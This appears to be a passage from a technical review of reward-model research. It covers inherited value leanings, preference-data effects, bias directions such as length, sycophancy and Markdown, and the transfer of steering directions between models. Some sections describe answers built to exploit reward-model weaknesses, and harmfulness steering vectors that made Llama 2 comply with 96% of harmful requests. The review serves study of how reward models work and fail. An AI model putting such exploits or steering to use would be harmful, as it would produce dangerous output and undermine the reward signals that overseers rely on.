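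A model could rank words highly just because they are common. The 2025 study found that common words tended to score higher, even as answers to the question about the worst thing. But this tendency would raise the same words under both questions, so it can't explain the reversal.

The evidence was weaker for other values. Llama models ranked words about authority higher than Gemma models did, and Gemma models ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher, but each difference held for both the best and the worst thing, so it could reflect familiarity with the words. The ranking did reverse for words about care, which Gemma models ranked higher than Llama models did as the best thing and lower as the worst.

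The same split between agency and communion appears in the base models. Christian and colleagues took 82 nouns that are single tokens in both vocabularies and measured the probability that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assigned to each as an answer. Llama ranked agency words higher and Gemma ranked communion words higher, and the pattern again reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The split appeared in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions, so it was there before instruction tuning.

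They also treated the difference between two language models as if it were a reward model. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model has a known best solution. If it had turned model 1 into model 2, the reward for an answer would have been

reward = c × log(p₂ / p₁) + a constant for each prompt

where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' probabilities for the answer and c is a positive constant. Answers that neither model would ever give can have extreme ratios, so Christian and colleagues multiplied the logarithm by the average of the two probabilities. They tested this score on a copy of Gemma that they had fine-tuned to answer with ten words about authority, and it recovered those words.

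With Gemma 2 2B as model 1 and Llama 3.2 3B as model 2, "Freedom" had the highest score among the roughly 85,500 shared tokens, and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 comparisons between a Llama 3 and a Gemma 2 model, and the gap generally grew with model size. This comparison used only one prompt, but it shows that the difference isn't limited to small models.

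### Training Llama and Gemma on the same comparisons

The public reward models differ in much more than their base model. To isolate the base model's effect, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same data and settings for both. They used low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. The training data came from Skywork's data set of about 77,000 comparisons and from samples of 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from Unified Feedback.

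In the Skywork runs, the gap between the two models was widest at the first checkpoint, after 1,000 steps. It narrowed over the next few thousand steps as the Gemma model began scoring words such as "choice" higher and the Llama model began scoring words such as "families" higher. The gap stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training and remained until the end.

More data reduced the gap, but in the Unified Feedback runs this took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Larger samples also meant more training steps, because every run made two passes through its data. The extra steps alone probably don't explain the improvement, since the Skywork gap stopped narrowing with two-thirds of the steps left. Even when the gap between two categories of words is small, the models may still disagree about other things.

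Two exceptions make 100,000 comparisons a poor rule of thumb. First, reward models built on Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion even more than Gemma's did, and their gap with the Llama models didn't narrow during training and remained at the largest sample size. Second, two public models, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, still showed a large gap after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their training included a regularizer, an extra term in the loss that preserves the model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved the base models' leanings. Nobody has tested this by training the same models without the regularizer.

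The effect of the "base model" in these experiments combines the effects of pretraining data, architecture, instruction tuning and a small difference in size. Low-rank adaptation may also preserve more of the base model than full fine-tuning would. But the preference data were identical, so they can't explain the gap, and the direction of the gap matches the base models' own probabilities.

### The released checkpoints

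Christian and colleagues have released model checkpoints from the controlled experiments, which covered three base models and five training sets. The team saved each model every 1,000 steps, so a researcher could follow an internal value direction through training and see whether two models' directions move closer together as the gap in their scores narrows.

The experiments provide part of the crossed design from the previous section, but the main thing missing is repeated runs. The paper mentions fixed random seeds and describes one run for each combination of base model and data, so we can't tell how much two Llama reward models would differ by chance. The two data sources also differ in size, since no Unified Feedback sample has exactly 77,000 comparisons. However, the training code is public and the models are small, so adding several seeds would take fairly little work and compute.

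*Helping or Herding?* provides the different pretraining seeds that these runs lack, with all 15 of its pretrained T5 models released, five for each size. A researcher would have to retrain the reward models, but the five models of each size have the same width and architecture, so they are a good test of whether a rotation is enough to align models from separate pretraining runs. T5 is an old design, though, and the results may not carry over to current language models.

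### What people prefer in different data sets

The base model had a large effect in Christian and colleagues' experiments, while the source of the preference data made little difference to the gap between agency and communion. The data matter a great deal for other qualities.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, compared seven preference data sets. For each data set, they represented the difference between the two answers in every pair numerically and trained a sparse autoencoder to break these differences into 32 features. They used a language model to describe each feature in words, then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

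People consistently preferred direct, relevant answers and structured formatting, but most other preferences depended on the data set. On LMArena, a website where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In HH-RLHF, a data set of answers compared for helpfulness and harmlessness, complying with a violent or illegal request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 points.

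Movva and colleagues compared preferences across five data sets by having a language model judge which answer showed more of a given feature, using 10,000 random pairs from each set. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. LMArena's voters strongly favoured an informal tone, while PRISM's participants, who discussed contested subjects such as religion and abortion, disliked it more than any other feature tested. Reward models that fit these different data sets well would have to disagree about such answers, whatever their base models.

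A small change in the training data can also have a large effect, even when the base model stays the same. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model from Llama 3.2 3B on LMArena's votes. It scored 8.9% on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%. They then reversed the labels of 1,000 pairs in which voters had preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal, and a reward model trained on the corrected data scored 46.2%. Performance on the other questions hardly changed.

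This result may be compatible with the persistent gap between Llama and Gemma because the comparisons test some qualities more than others. Movva and colleagues point out that a data set can't measure a preference for a quality if the two answers in each pair never differ in it. LMArena has many pairs in which only one answer is a refusal, so its labels strongly affect how a reward model scores refusals. Few everyday comparisons depend on whether freedom is better than love. If the labels contain little information about a quality, training does little to change what the model inherited from its base model.

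This explanation is plausible but untested. One could test it by counting how often the answers in Skywork's data differ in agency and communion, then adding comparisons in which this difference decides the preferred answer. If the explanation is right, a few thousand of these should close the gap faster than 100,000 ordinary comparisons.

### Disagreement on ordinary answers

One-word answers probably exaggerate the influence of the base model, because they are unlike typical training data. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured disagreement on ordinary chatbot answers. Three public reward models ranked ten Qwen3-8B answers to each of 300 HH-RLHF prompts. UltraRM-13B disagreed with Skywork's Llama-based model on 31.0% of answer pairs and with a newer, Qwen-based Skywork model on 40.3%. It chose the same best answer as the Llama-based model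 for 35.7% of prompts and as the Qwen-based model for 19.7%, compared with 10% by chance.

The table puts these results on the same scale as the earlier ones. The last column converts τ to a correlation, assuming the scores are jointly normal.

| Reward models compared | Pairs in the same order | Kendall's τ | Approximate correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, same pretraining run, dialogue | 86% | 0.72 | 0.90 |
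| T5, different pretraining runs, dialogue | 81% | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Ten public models, people, things and concepts (average) | 78% | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| UltraRM and Skywork-Llama | 69% | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| UltraRM and Skywork-Qwen | 60% | 0.19 | 0.30 |

The rows use different texts, so only large differences between rows are informative. For example, ten answers from one modern chatbot may be similar in quality, which would lower the agreement between any two reward models. Measuring how much of the 31% or 40% is noise would require two versions of UltraRM that differ only in seed.

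Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in preference data and annotators. Differences between the base models would explain it equally well, because UltraRM and Skywork-Llama both come from the Llama family and Skywork-Qwen does not. Comparing the two Skywork models wouldn't separate these explanations, because the models belong to different generations with different training data.

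### What scores imply about directions

Disagreement in scores limits how closely two reward heads can match. With a least-squares map between two models, the data-weighted cosine between their heads equals the correlation between their scores divided by √R². Here R² is the share of one model's score variance that the other's activations predict. For UltraRM and Skywork-Qwen, the correlation on answers to the same prompt is about 0.30. If R² were 0.90, the cosine would be about 0.32, an angle of 71 or 72 degrees.

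UltraRM and Skywork-Llama could still represent individual qualities in the same way. Suppose two reward models have identical activations, with perpendicular directions for helpfulness and harmlessness, and that the two qualities are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. One model's reward head gives helpfulness three times the weight of harmlessness, and the other's does the reverse. Their scores then correlate at 0.6, and they rank 30% of pairs in opposite orders. UltraRM and Skywork-Llama disagree almost exactly this often, so disagreement of this size is compatible with completely shared directions.

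High agreement is just as hard to interpret, since it can come from shared errors. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues) measured the biases of five strong reward models and found persistent problems with length, overconfidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). If two models both overrate long answers, their scores will correlate more strongly on any texts that vary in length. This can happen even if the models have different directions for length and share no direction for quality.

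The inherited gap between Llama and Gemma probably comes from parts of the network other than the reward head. A reward head usually starts with random weights, so it can't have inherited a preference for "freedom" or "love". The two random heads could have produced the gap by chance, but that is unlikely because the gap matches the base models' probabilities.

This could happen in at least two ways. Llama and Gemma might arrange the directions for agency, communion and general quality differently, so that learning to reward good answers also raises the scores of agency words in one model and communion words in the other. Or the arrangement might be the same, but one-word answers might lie at different distances along those directions. Researchers can't tell which is true from scores alone, but they could find out from the released checkpoints by computing a quality direction from ordinary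 answers in each model and measuring its angles with the agency and communion directions.

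## What has been found inside reward models

Researchers have found that, in reward models from several families, simple classifiers can detect qualities such as helpfulness from the activations, and removing a single direction can correct some biases. These studies show that reward models hold similar kinds of information. They reveal little about whether the models arrange it in the same way, because they computed directions separately in each model and never mapped them onto another model's.

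### How the score builds up

Nadaf traced the score gap between preferred and rejected answers through the layers of Skywork and ArmoRM, then matched the two models' curves by relative depth and correlated them. The correlation was 0.846 for helpfulness, 0.807 for safety and 0.844 for correctness. Each figure comes from one pair of answers, so we can't tell how typical it is.

Two rising curves can also correlate strongly even if they rise at different depths. For example, if the gap grows in proportion to relative depth x (from 0 to 1) in one model and to x⁵ in the other, it reaches half its final size after 50% of the layers in the first model and 87% in the second. The two curves still correlate at 0.82, so models with correlations of 0.81 to 0.85 could develop the gap at quite different depths. Correlating the changes from one layer to the next, over many pairs of answers, would be more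 informative.

Nadaf also split the final gap into the contributions of 64 blocks. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. In both models, the last feed-forward block was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of 200 pairs, whether the quality was helpfulness, safety or correctness. The top-ten lists varied more between qualities in ArmoRM, where any two shared six to eight blocks, than in Skywork, where any two shared at least nine.

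Nadaf attributes ArmoRM's less regular pattern to its 19 objectives, but ArmoRM's activations come from an ordinary reward model with a single score. To build ArmoRM, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024, *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*) froze a Llama 3 8B reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss and fitted the 19 objectives as linear regressions on its last activation. The frozen model is almost certainly FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, because RLHFlow's model card, *ArmoRM Llama3 8B v0.1*, lists the same scores for it on all six benchmarks.

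ArmoRM's blocks therefore add exactly the same vectors to the activation as FsfairX's do. Only the axis along which Nadaf measured them is different. Repeating the analysis on FsfairX with its own head would show whether the irregular pattern comes from the objectives or from the underlying model. Because the two models share these blocks, results for ArmoRM and for FsfairX, which appears in two of the studies below, don't count as independent evidence.

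The axis isn't quite ArmoRM's own either, because the plain mean that Nadaf's library uses leaves out a correction for length as well as the gate. Before combining the objectives, Wang and colleagues subtract from each one a multiple λₖ of the verbosity objective, chosen so that the corrected objective has no rank correlation with verbosity on a reference data set. With gate weights gₖ, the effective head is

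g₁(w₁ − λ₁w_verbosity) + … + g₁₉(w₁₉ − λ₁₉w_verbosity)

The gate's weights can't be negative, but the correction can make verbosity count against an answer. In the example on RLHFlow's model card, verbosity ends up with a weight of −0.109, compared with +0.053 in the plain mean.

Skywork gave lower scores to more confident and more heavily formatted versions of an answer, while ArmoRM gave them higher scores. Both strongly penalised flattery. Nadaf tested only two pairs for each of these changes, so the difference between the models is tentative. Both models come from the Llama 3 family, so even solid agreement between them could reflect shared ancestry. The matching curves are at most evidence of similar timing, which is weaker than any of the four senses of "shared" set out at the start.

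### Reading named qualities from the activations

MRMBench, the benchmark in *Probing Preference Representations*, covers many more models. For each of six qualities (harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity), it trains a new linear classifier on the frozen model's last activation. Each classifier is trained on about 10,000 to 15,000 rated answers and tested on about 1,000 new ones. In the easier version, with two labels per quality, eleven models trained on preferences had average accuracies between 71.3% and 79.6%.

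Language models not trained as reward models did nearly as well. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct averaged 75.2%, compared with 79.6% for the best reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B. In the harder, three-label version, Llama 2 13B Chat and the reward model UltraRM-13B both averaged 59.8%. Most of what the classifiers detected was therefore probably present before reward training.

Some of the classifiers may be giving the most common label every time instead of reading anything from the models. Five of the eleven models score exactly 90.9% on complexity, and three score exactly 82.2% on verbosity. Classifiers trained on different models would rarely tie this often unless many of them were guessing this way. If 90.9% of the test answers share a label, Gemma 2 2B's 88.4% on complexity is worse than always guessing that label. Publishing how common each label is in the test set would settle this.

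Even perfect accuracy in every model wouldn't show that the models share the same directions, because a new classifier is trained for each model and can use whichever direction works best there. The benchmark therefore supports the claim that the same information can be decoded from different models, but it doesn't establish whether they arrange that information in the same way.

It could still be used for a test of arrangement. With six qualities, the permutation test described earlier could reach a p-value as low as 0.0014 for two models. An analyst would convert each classifier's readout into an activation pattern and compare the two models' tables of 15 pairwise cosines. Five of the six qualities come from ratings of the same data set, HelpSteer, and these tend to rise and fall together, so the analyst would also have to run the test on the base models.

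ArmoRM seems not to need classifiers, because its 19 directions are already named. One informal audit checked how often each named objective scored the preferred answer higher. Only one of the 19 passed on 800 pairs from HH-RLHF, compared with 17 on RewardBench and 18 on HelpSteer2, a newer set of ratings from HelpSteer's developer.

The 18 objectives that failed in the first result scored below the pass mark of 65% accuracy, but at least three of them did better than chance. They scored between 57% and 61%, while guessing on 800 pairs would rarely exceed 54%. The helpfulness objective scored 42.9%, which is clearly worse than guessing, and the choice of pairs may be the reason. In one part of HH-RLHF, people chose the more helpful answer, and in another they chose the less harmful one. The audit used the first 800 pairs, not a random sample. If most of these came from the harmlessness part,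 the preferred answer would often have been the less forthcoming one.

Passing is also poor evidence that an objective's name is right, because an objective that tracked general quality would pass on RewardBench whatever its label. On 200 HelpSteer2 pairs that differed mainly in helpfulness, the helpfulness objective picked the better answer 67% of the time, compared with 71% for the "safety" objective and 72% for "engagement". These differences are small enough to be noise, but the helpfulness objective should have had a clear lead if its label were correct. The verbosity objective scored much higher, 95%, on pairs that differed mainly in verbosity, although ArmoRM had learned this objective from the original HelpSteer ratings.

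The audit reports results for objectives called "engagement", "relevance" and "depth", but ArmoRM's published list has no objectives with these names. The audit apparently mislabeled some of the outputs, and those outputs still passed on RewardBench. An analyst should therefore check that a "helpfulness" direction succeeds on pairs that differ in helpfulness and does worse on pairs that differ in something else before comparing it across models.

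### Biases that removing a direction corrects

A classifier shows that information is present, while removing a direction shows whether the score depends on it. If p is a direction of length 1, removing it from the last activation leaves h − (p·h)p, and the score becomes (ignoring the constant b)

w·h − (w·p)(p·h) = (w − (w·p)p)·h

Removing p from the activation therefore has the same effect as removing it from the head. Fein and colleagues removed it from the activation, and Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, removed it from the head. Both computed p separately for each model, as a mean difference.

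Fein and colleagues tested five reward models. Three came from the same developer and training procedure but were built on different base models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 0.6B. The other two were a Llama-based model from the Allen Institute for AI and an older model built on DeBERTa. To find a length direction, the researchers compared long and short correct answers to the same school maths questions. The DeBERTa model favoured long answers, while several of the newer models penalised length so much that they sometimes preferred a short wrong answer.

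Removing the length direction reduced both kinds of error. On a new set of maths questions with 64 answers each, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the share of correct choices rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. Removing a single direction also reduced the penalty for expressing uncertainty in all five models and the effect of an answer's position in multiple-choice questions in three of them.

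Linear correction didn't work for sycophancy. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the models could otherwise get right, they favored the user's answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing the agreement direction couldn't lower this rate without also making the models reject correct suggestions or causing other problems. Fein and colleagues also found that sensitivity to the writing style of particular language models is hard to correct linearly.

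Sycophancy may still have a linear direction. If agreeing with a correct suggestion moves the activation in the same way as agreeing with a wrong one, the direction would be perfectly linear, but removing it would do as much harm as good. Fein and colleagues point to an overlap of this kind. The biases that this method reduces are probably close to one direction, whereas the others may be spread over several or share one with something useful.

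One of their results is evidence against assuming that a direction plays the same role in every model. They added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and measured the correlation between the level a model preferred and whether it had got the question right. Fully removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in the Qwen3 8B model and lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in the Llama model. Although the directions were found in the same way and the developer used the same training procedure for both models, the directions seem to have carried mostly bias in the Qwen model and mostly useful information in the Llama model.

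Liu and colleagues tested eight reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters on 1,203 pairs of answers. Each pair has one sound answer and one that exploits a particular weakness, such as a bias toward fake authority or toward answers without caveats. The models differed in which weaknesses they showed. In one category of fake authority, InternLM2-1.8B scored the sound answer higher 94% of the time, while a 0.6-billion-parameter Skywork model did so only 34% of the time. When the bad answer left out necessary caveats, a Llama-based model called GRM scored the sound answer higher 21% of the time and InternLM2-20B 77%. As with differences in overall scores, these differences could arise because the models have different directions or because they weight the same directions differently.

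For each model, Liu and colleagues chose the three or four categories with the most failures, drawn from professional fields such as law. In each category, they averaged the activation differences between the bad and sound answers over the pairs that had fooled the model to get a direction. They then removed all of these directions from the head, subtracting somewhat more than the full component in most models. On new pairs from the chosen categories, the models preferred the sound answer 86% of the time on average, up from 62%. This gain is good evidence that each model's directions capture something real about its own failures.

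The evidence that these failures span several dimensions is weaker. Liu and colleagues split each direction into a part along a general style direction and a remainder. Removing only the style part lowered the success rate by 0.8 points, removing only the remainder raised it by 5.3, and removing the whole direction raised it by 16.7. They conclude that the parts interact, but the same pattern could arise without interaction because the success rate depends only on which answer scores higher. For example, if a bad answer scores 1.0 higher than a good one, with 0.4 of that lead coming from style and 0.6 from the remainder, removing either part still leaves the bad answer ahead, while removing both eliminates its lead. The success rate can therefore rise sharply even when the effects on the score simply add up.

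Noise alone would also make three or four estimated directions differ, so they would span several dimensions even if the underlying directions were the same. The training set has only about 20 pairs per category, so a direction estimated from the fooled pairs may be based on ten or fewer. Repeating the estimate on split halves would show how many of the dimensions are not just noise.

Choosing only fooled pairs also makes the directions more similar to the head by construction. Liu and colleagues report that this choice raised the average cosine between the directions and the head from −0.05 to 0.24, and they interpret the increase as evidence that the fooled pairs isolate what the model rewards. But a pair counts as fooled only if w·(h_bad − h_sound) is positive, where w is the head, so the average difference over such pairs must have a positive cosine with w. Ten fooled pairs would give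 a cosine of about 0.25 even if the differences were pure noise with 1% of their variance along the head.

One of their measurements can be compared across models without a map. The average cosine between the failure directions and the style direction ranges from 0.17 to 0.65 (about 80 to 49 degrees). Both extremes come from the InternLM2 family, at 20 billion and 1.8 billion parameters. This is only limited evidence against a fixed arrangement across models, because the chosen categories differ between models and noisy estimates lower the cosine.

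### What reward training changes

Comparing models trained from the same starting point avoids most of the difficulty with coordinates. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* used 54 small reward models built from six versions of SmolLM2 and GPT-2. For each version, the study trained separate models on comparisons for helpfulness, comparisons for harmlessness, and both, with three random seeds each. It then selected the neurons (individual coordinates inside the layers) whose average activation was in the top 10% for each model.

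The selected neurons in the helpfulness and harmlessness models overlapped by 50%, measured as the number of shared neurons divided by the number in either set. Random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer overlapped by 30%. This is a fairer baseline than sampling from the whole network, because the selected neurons are concentrated in certain layers. But it doesn't account for both models starting from the same weights. Neurons that were highly active in the base model would tend to stay highly active in both. Selecting neurons in the base model would show how much of the 50% was inherited.

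In models trained on both kinds of comparison, setting the shared neurons to zero lowered accuracy by 10.0 points on safety tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests. Setting either group of unshared neurons to zero lowered it by at most 1.2 points. If the helpfulness and harmlessness sets are the same size, the shared group is twice as large as either unshared group, but this size difference explains only part of the gap in accuracy loss.

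Yet the same neurons can push a score in opposite directions. The study copied the shared neurons' activations into the mixed model, first from the helpfulness model and then from the harmlessness model, and recorded whether both changes moved accuracy the same way. On a scale from −1 (always opposite) to 1 (always the same), the safety tests gave −0.50, compared with 0.38 for random neurons. The helpfulness tests gave −0.04, compared with 0.09, so the evidence for conflict comes almost entirely from the safety tests. Models can use the same neurons without sharing a direction, just as (1, 1) and (1, −1) use the same two coordinates equally but are perpendicular.

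Puri and Prakash found that harmful training reversed the preferences of a Llama-based and a Qwen-based reward model but barely moved the models' heads. They also trained a control on 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers, with the politer answer in each pair marked as preferred. They then measured the angle between the head and the average activation for harmful advice, and the same angle for sound advice. The table shows the angle for harmful advice minus the angle for sound advice, so a positive number means sound advice is closer to the head.

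| Further training | Llama model | Qwen model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9° | 9.0° |
| Politer answers preferred | 1.2° | 1.4° |
| Harmful answers preferred | −1.1° to −1.4° | −1.2° to −1.3° |

Most of the change is unrelated to harm, since training on politeness also removed 85% to 92% of the original difference. Only the last two or three degrees depend on the content. The order of the changes during training also fits this. After 10 of the 63 training steps on harmful pairs, the difference had shrunk by about 70% in the Llama model and 60% in the Qwen model, but both still scored the sound advice higher in more than nine out of ten pairs.

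Preference training can also move sound and harmful answers further apart. Puri and Prakash trained the underlying language models on the same harmful pairs with direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a model's probabilities without using a reward head. In the Llama model, the angle between the final activations of sound and harmful answers grew from 19 degrees to between 51 and 56 degrees.

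The two reward models changed in much the same way, although they have different base models. But they share a developer and preference data, and nearly every result comes from a single training run. The similarity is also measured relative to each model's own reward head, so it doesn't show that the two models represent harmful advice along matching directions.

The politeness control shows that a short final round of training on something unrelated can remove most of the difference between sound and harmful advice at the token where the head computes the score. Two reward models that had learned the same thing might therefore look very different when compared, because of their last thousand training pairs.

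Puri and Prakash trained one copy of each model on harmful medical advice and another on harmful financial advice, but they don't address whether the two copies' activations moved in similar directions. Both copies start from the same coordinates, so an analyst could subtract the original model's activations from each copy's and take the cosine between the average changes. If the two changes were closer in direction to each other than either was to the politeness control's change, different data would have produced a common direction within one base model.

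### Which controls the studies used

The table compares these studies with the controls described earlier. "Together" means that the base model and the training data changed at the same time, so the study can't separate their effects.

| Study | Different bases | Different preference data | Control or null | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadaf | Only within the Llama 3 family | Together | None for the curves | Similar timing, on one pair per quality |
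| *Probing Preference Representations* | Yes | Together | Models without reward training | Shared decodability |
| Fein and colleagues | Yes, three with the same training procedure | Together, in the other two | None between models | Decodable biases that affect the score |
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | Together | None between models | Separate failure directions in each model |
| *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension* | Six small ones | Yes, for each base | Random neurons from the same layers | Shared neurons within one base |
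| Puri and Prakash | Two | Yes, for each base | Politeness training | Similar changes relative to each head |
| Audit of ArmoRM | No | No | Guessing, at 50% | Caution about labels |

Only the neuron study used a null that preserves some of the models' structure, and it applied this null to overlap within a base model. None of the studies reports a calibrated score for comparing directions in different models. The three Skywork models that Fein and colleagues tested would be a convenient place to start, because directions for length, uncertainty, position and agreement have already been found in each. Four directions in three models are enough for a permutation test of their arrangement. Comparing the same four directions in the Llama and Qwen models before reward training would then show how much of any match came from that training.

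## Whether a direction from one model works in another

Formatting features found in one reward model also change the scores of other reward models built on the same base model. Researchers have also transferred directions between language models with different base models, but seldom with controls strict enough to show what was transferred. No published study appears to have transferred a value direction between reward models with different base models, although the test requires only two public models and a large set of texts.

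### Why a small angle is not enough

Two directions can be close in angle and still have very different effects on the reward. Suppose a unit of helpfulness moves model A's activation by (1, 0), and a direction carried over from model B is (0.9, 0.436), which gives a cosine similarity of 0.9. If A's reward head is (1, −2), adding A's own direction raises the score by 1, but adding B's raises it by only about 0.03, because the head's weight of −2 on the second component cancels nearly all of the gain from the first.

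Similar failures occur even within a single language model, where a bad map between models can't be the cause. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studied function vectors, which are directions that make a model perform a particular task. In one Llama model, 4,616 pairs of vectors from different prompt templates had a cosine similarity above 0.80, yet a vector from one template achieved less than 40% accuracy on the other. After accounting for the task, cosine similarity explained at most 1.1 additional percentage points of the variance in accuracy.

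*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) made 1,176 measurements across four models of how vectors for one behaviour affected other behaviours. The rank correlation between the vectors' cosine similarity and the effect was 0.29, but it fell to 0.04 when signs were ignored. Cosine similarity therefore weakly predicted the direction of the effect and barely predicted its size. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) found cosine similarities of 0.30 to 0.64 in Qwen-3.5 9B between vectors that had no effect on behaviour.

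### Formatting features in Llama reward models

The closest evidence on reward models concerns Markdown, the markup that produces headings, bold text and lists. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to stop reward models from favouring answers just because they contain Markdown. They had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 pairs of answers with the same wording, one with Markdown and one without. They ran both versions through a reward model and broke its activations into features with public sparse autoencoders trained on the base model Llama 3.1 8B.

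The method ranks a feature highly if it is much more active in the Markdown version and the difference is consistent across pairs. Sun and colleagues kept the top ten features from the first ten layers. To correct a score, they set these features to zero, rebuilt the activations from the remaining features and passed them to the next layer.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on RM-Bench, which has three splits. The better answer has the richer style in the Easy split, the worse answer has it in the Hard split, and the two styles match in the Normal split. A reward model that gives higher scores to length and formatting will therefore do well on Easy and badly on Hard. Removing features found in the same model that was being tested raised Hard accuracy by 3.4 to 10.3 points in all six Llama-based reward models.

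The transfer test involved removing the ten features found in Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B from the other five models. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Reward model | Hard, own features | Hard, Skywork's features | Normal, Skywork's features | Easy, Skywork's features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRM | +7.4 | +8.6 | −3.4 | −11.9 |
| URM | +7.3 | +14.2 | −1.1 | −11.2 |
| Base-RM | +3.4 | +1.3 | −3.2 | −13.1 |
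| Instruct-RM | +6.3 | +8.2 | −0.1 | −14.8 |
| Tulu 3 | +10.3 | +28.4 | −10.4 | −37.7 |

Random damage can't explain all of this, because it would pull every split towards 50%. Hard accuracy reached 67.9% in URM and 62.3% in Tulu 3, and Normal accuracy barely changed in URM and Instruct-RM. But the correction overshot in Tulu 3, where accuracy fell from 91.9% to 54.2% on Easy and rose from 33.9% to 62.3% on Hard. The model had gone from rewarding rich formatting to slightly penalising it. Average accuracy fell in four of the five models. Sun and colleagues suggest that the models share the features but rely on them to different degrees.

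In four of the five models, Skywork's features affected Hard accuracy more than the model's own features did, which would be odd if the transferred features were only imperfect copies of the model's own. One possible reason is that rebuilding the activations introduces errors, which could vary with the layers the chosen features are in. Rebuilding the activations without removing any features would measure this error. Removing ten random features that are about as active as the chosen ones would show how much the effect depends on which features are removed.

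Sun and colleagues tried subtracting the mean difference between Markdown and plain activations, which lowered average accuracy to between 47.6% and 59.5%. They conclude that debiasing requires sparse features. But the mean difference at each layer includes what earlier layers contributed, so subtracting it at successive layers removes much the same difference repeatedly. Removing a single direction once, as Fein and colleagues did for length, would be a fairer comparison.

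### Shared ancestry and different bases

The SteerRM transfer didn't require a map because all six models descend from Llama 3.1 8B, and one set of autoencoders works for all of them. The autoencoders reconstructed the Skywork model's activations well in the first ten layers but much worse after that. This suggests that reward training leaves the base model's coordinates largely intact in the early layers and changes them more in the later ones.

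Most of the formatting features were in layers 1 to 3 and respond to marks such as the double asterisks around bold text. The experiment is therefore good evidence that several reward models inherit the same Markdown detectors, but much weaker evidence about qualities such as helpfulness, which may depend on later layers. Two of the five target models are also closely related to the source model. URM was fine-tuned from it, and QRM was built on a later version of it. The other three all come from the Allen Institute for AI.

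Sun and colleagues also applied their method to a reward model with a different base model, Gemma, and improved its Hard accuracy by 5.7 points. They found this model's features separately, using autoencoders made for Gemma, and didn't transfer any direction from another model.

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) transferred weights for training pairs, rather than a direction, between base models. They estimated how giving more weight to each of 74,508 comparisons would change a Gemma 2 9B reward model's errors on RM-Bench. They then chose weights to reduce its bias towards style and retrained it, which raised Hard accuracy by 14.2 points. The same weights raised it by 16.0 points in Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 in Gemma 2 27B, but by only 2.8 in Llama 3.1 8B. Directions in activations may transfer differently from data weights, but the much smaller gain in Llama is a reason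 to test the SteerRM result on other base models before assuming it holds for them.

### Steering vectors between different base models

Language models provide more direct evidence, because researchers have transferred steering vectors between them using fitted maps. In *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this with chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, for eleven concepts including harmfulness, refusal, sycophancy and happiness. For each concept, they ran contrasting texts through two models, fitted a least-squares map between the models' last-token activations, and used the map to transfer the steering vector from one model to the other.

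Vectors from the other models seem to work about as well in Llama 2 as its own. Without steering, Llama 2 gave no harmful answers to 50 harmful requests. With its own harmfulness vector or one from either of the other models, 96% of its answers were harmful. On multiple-choice questions about corrigibility, Llama 2's own vector raised the probability of the target answer from 63.8% to 91.2%, and the other models' vectors raised it to 91.4%.

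For most of the concepts, however, algebra nearly guarantees this match. Let the rows of X and Y be the two models' activations for the same texts. A mean difference in the source model is a weighted sum of the rows of X, so v_source = cX, where c contains the weights. Huang and colleagues had 128 to 1,000 items per concept and activations with 3,584 or 4,096 dimensions. With so few texts, a least-squares map M can usually fit perfectly, so that XM = Y. Then

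v_source M = cXM = cY = v_target.

For the seven concepts whose steering vectors are mean differences, the map returns the target model's own vector. For the other four, including harmfulness, Huang and colleagues used the first principal component of the differences, so the map returns a weighted sum of the target model's own differences. This sum may not exactly match the target model's own vector, but it still comes from that model's activations for the concept.

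A second experiment avoids this problem by fitting the map on texts about a different concept. The share of harmful answers averaged 51% across the six pairs of source and target models, ranging from 32% to 94%, compared with at most 4% without steering. So harmfulness vectors transfer between these base models, but less well than the first experiment suggests. Huang and colleagues tuned the strength of these vectors by hand for each pair of models.

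The other results are mixed. In the published table, transferred vectors did worse than no steering in 22 of 108 comparisons, though Huang and colleagues report 17 of 216. Of those 22 failures, 16 came from the 42 comparisons that rated open-ended answers, where even a model's own vector did worse than no steering in 5 of 21 cases. Transfer was more reliable on multiple-choice questions, with 4 failures in 42 comparisons. But the maps for these concepts came from other multiple-choice texts, so they may partly capture the question format.

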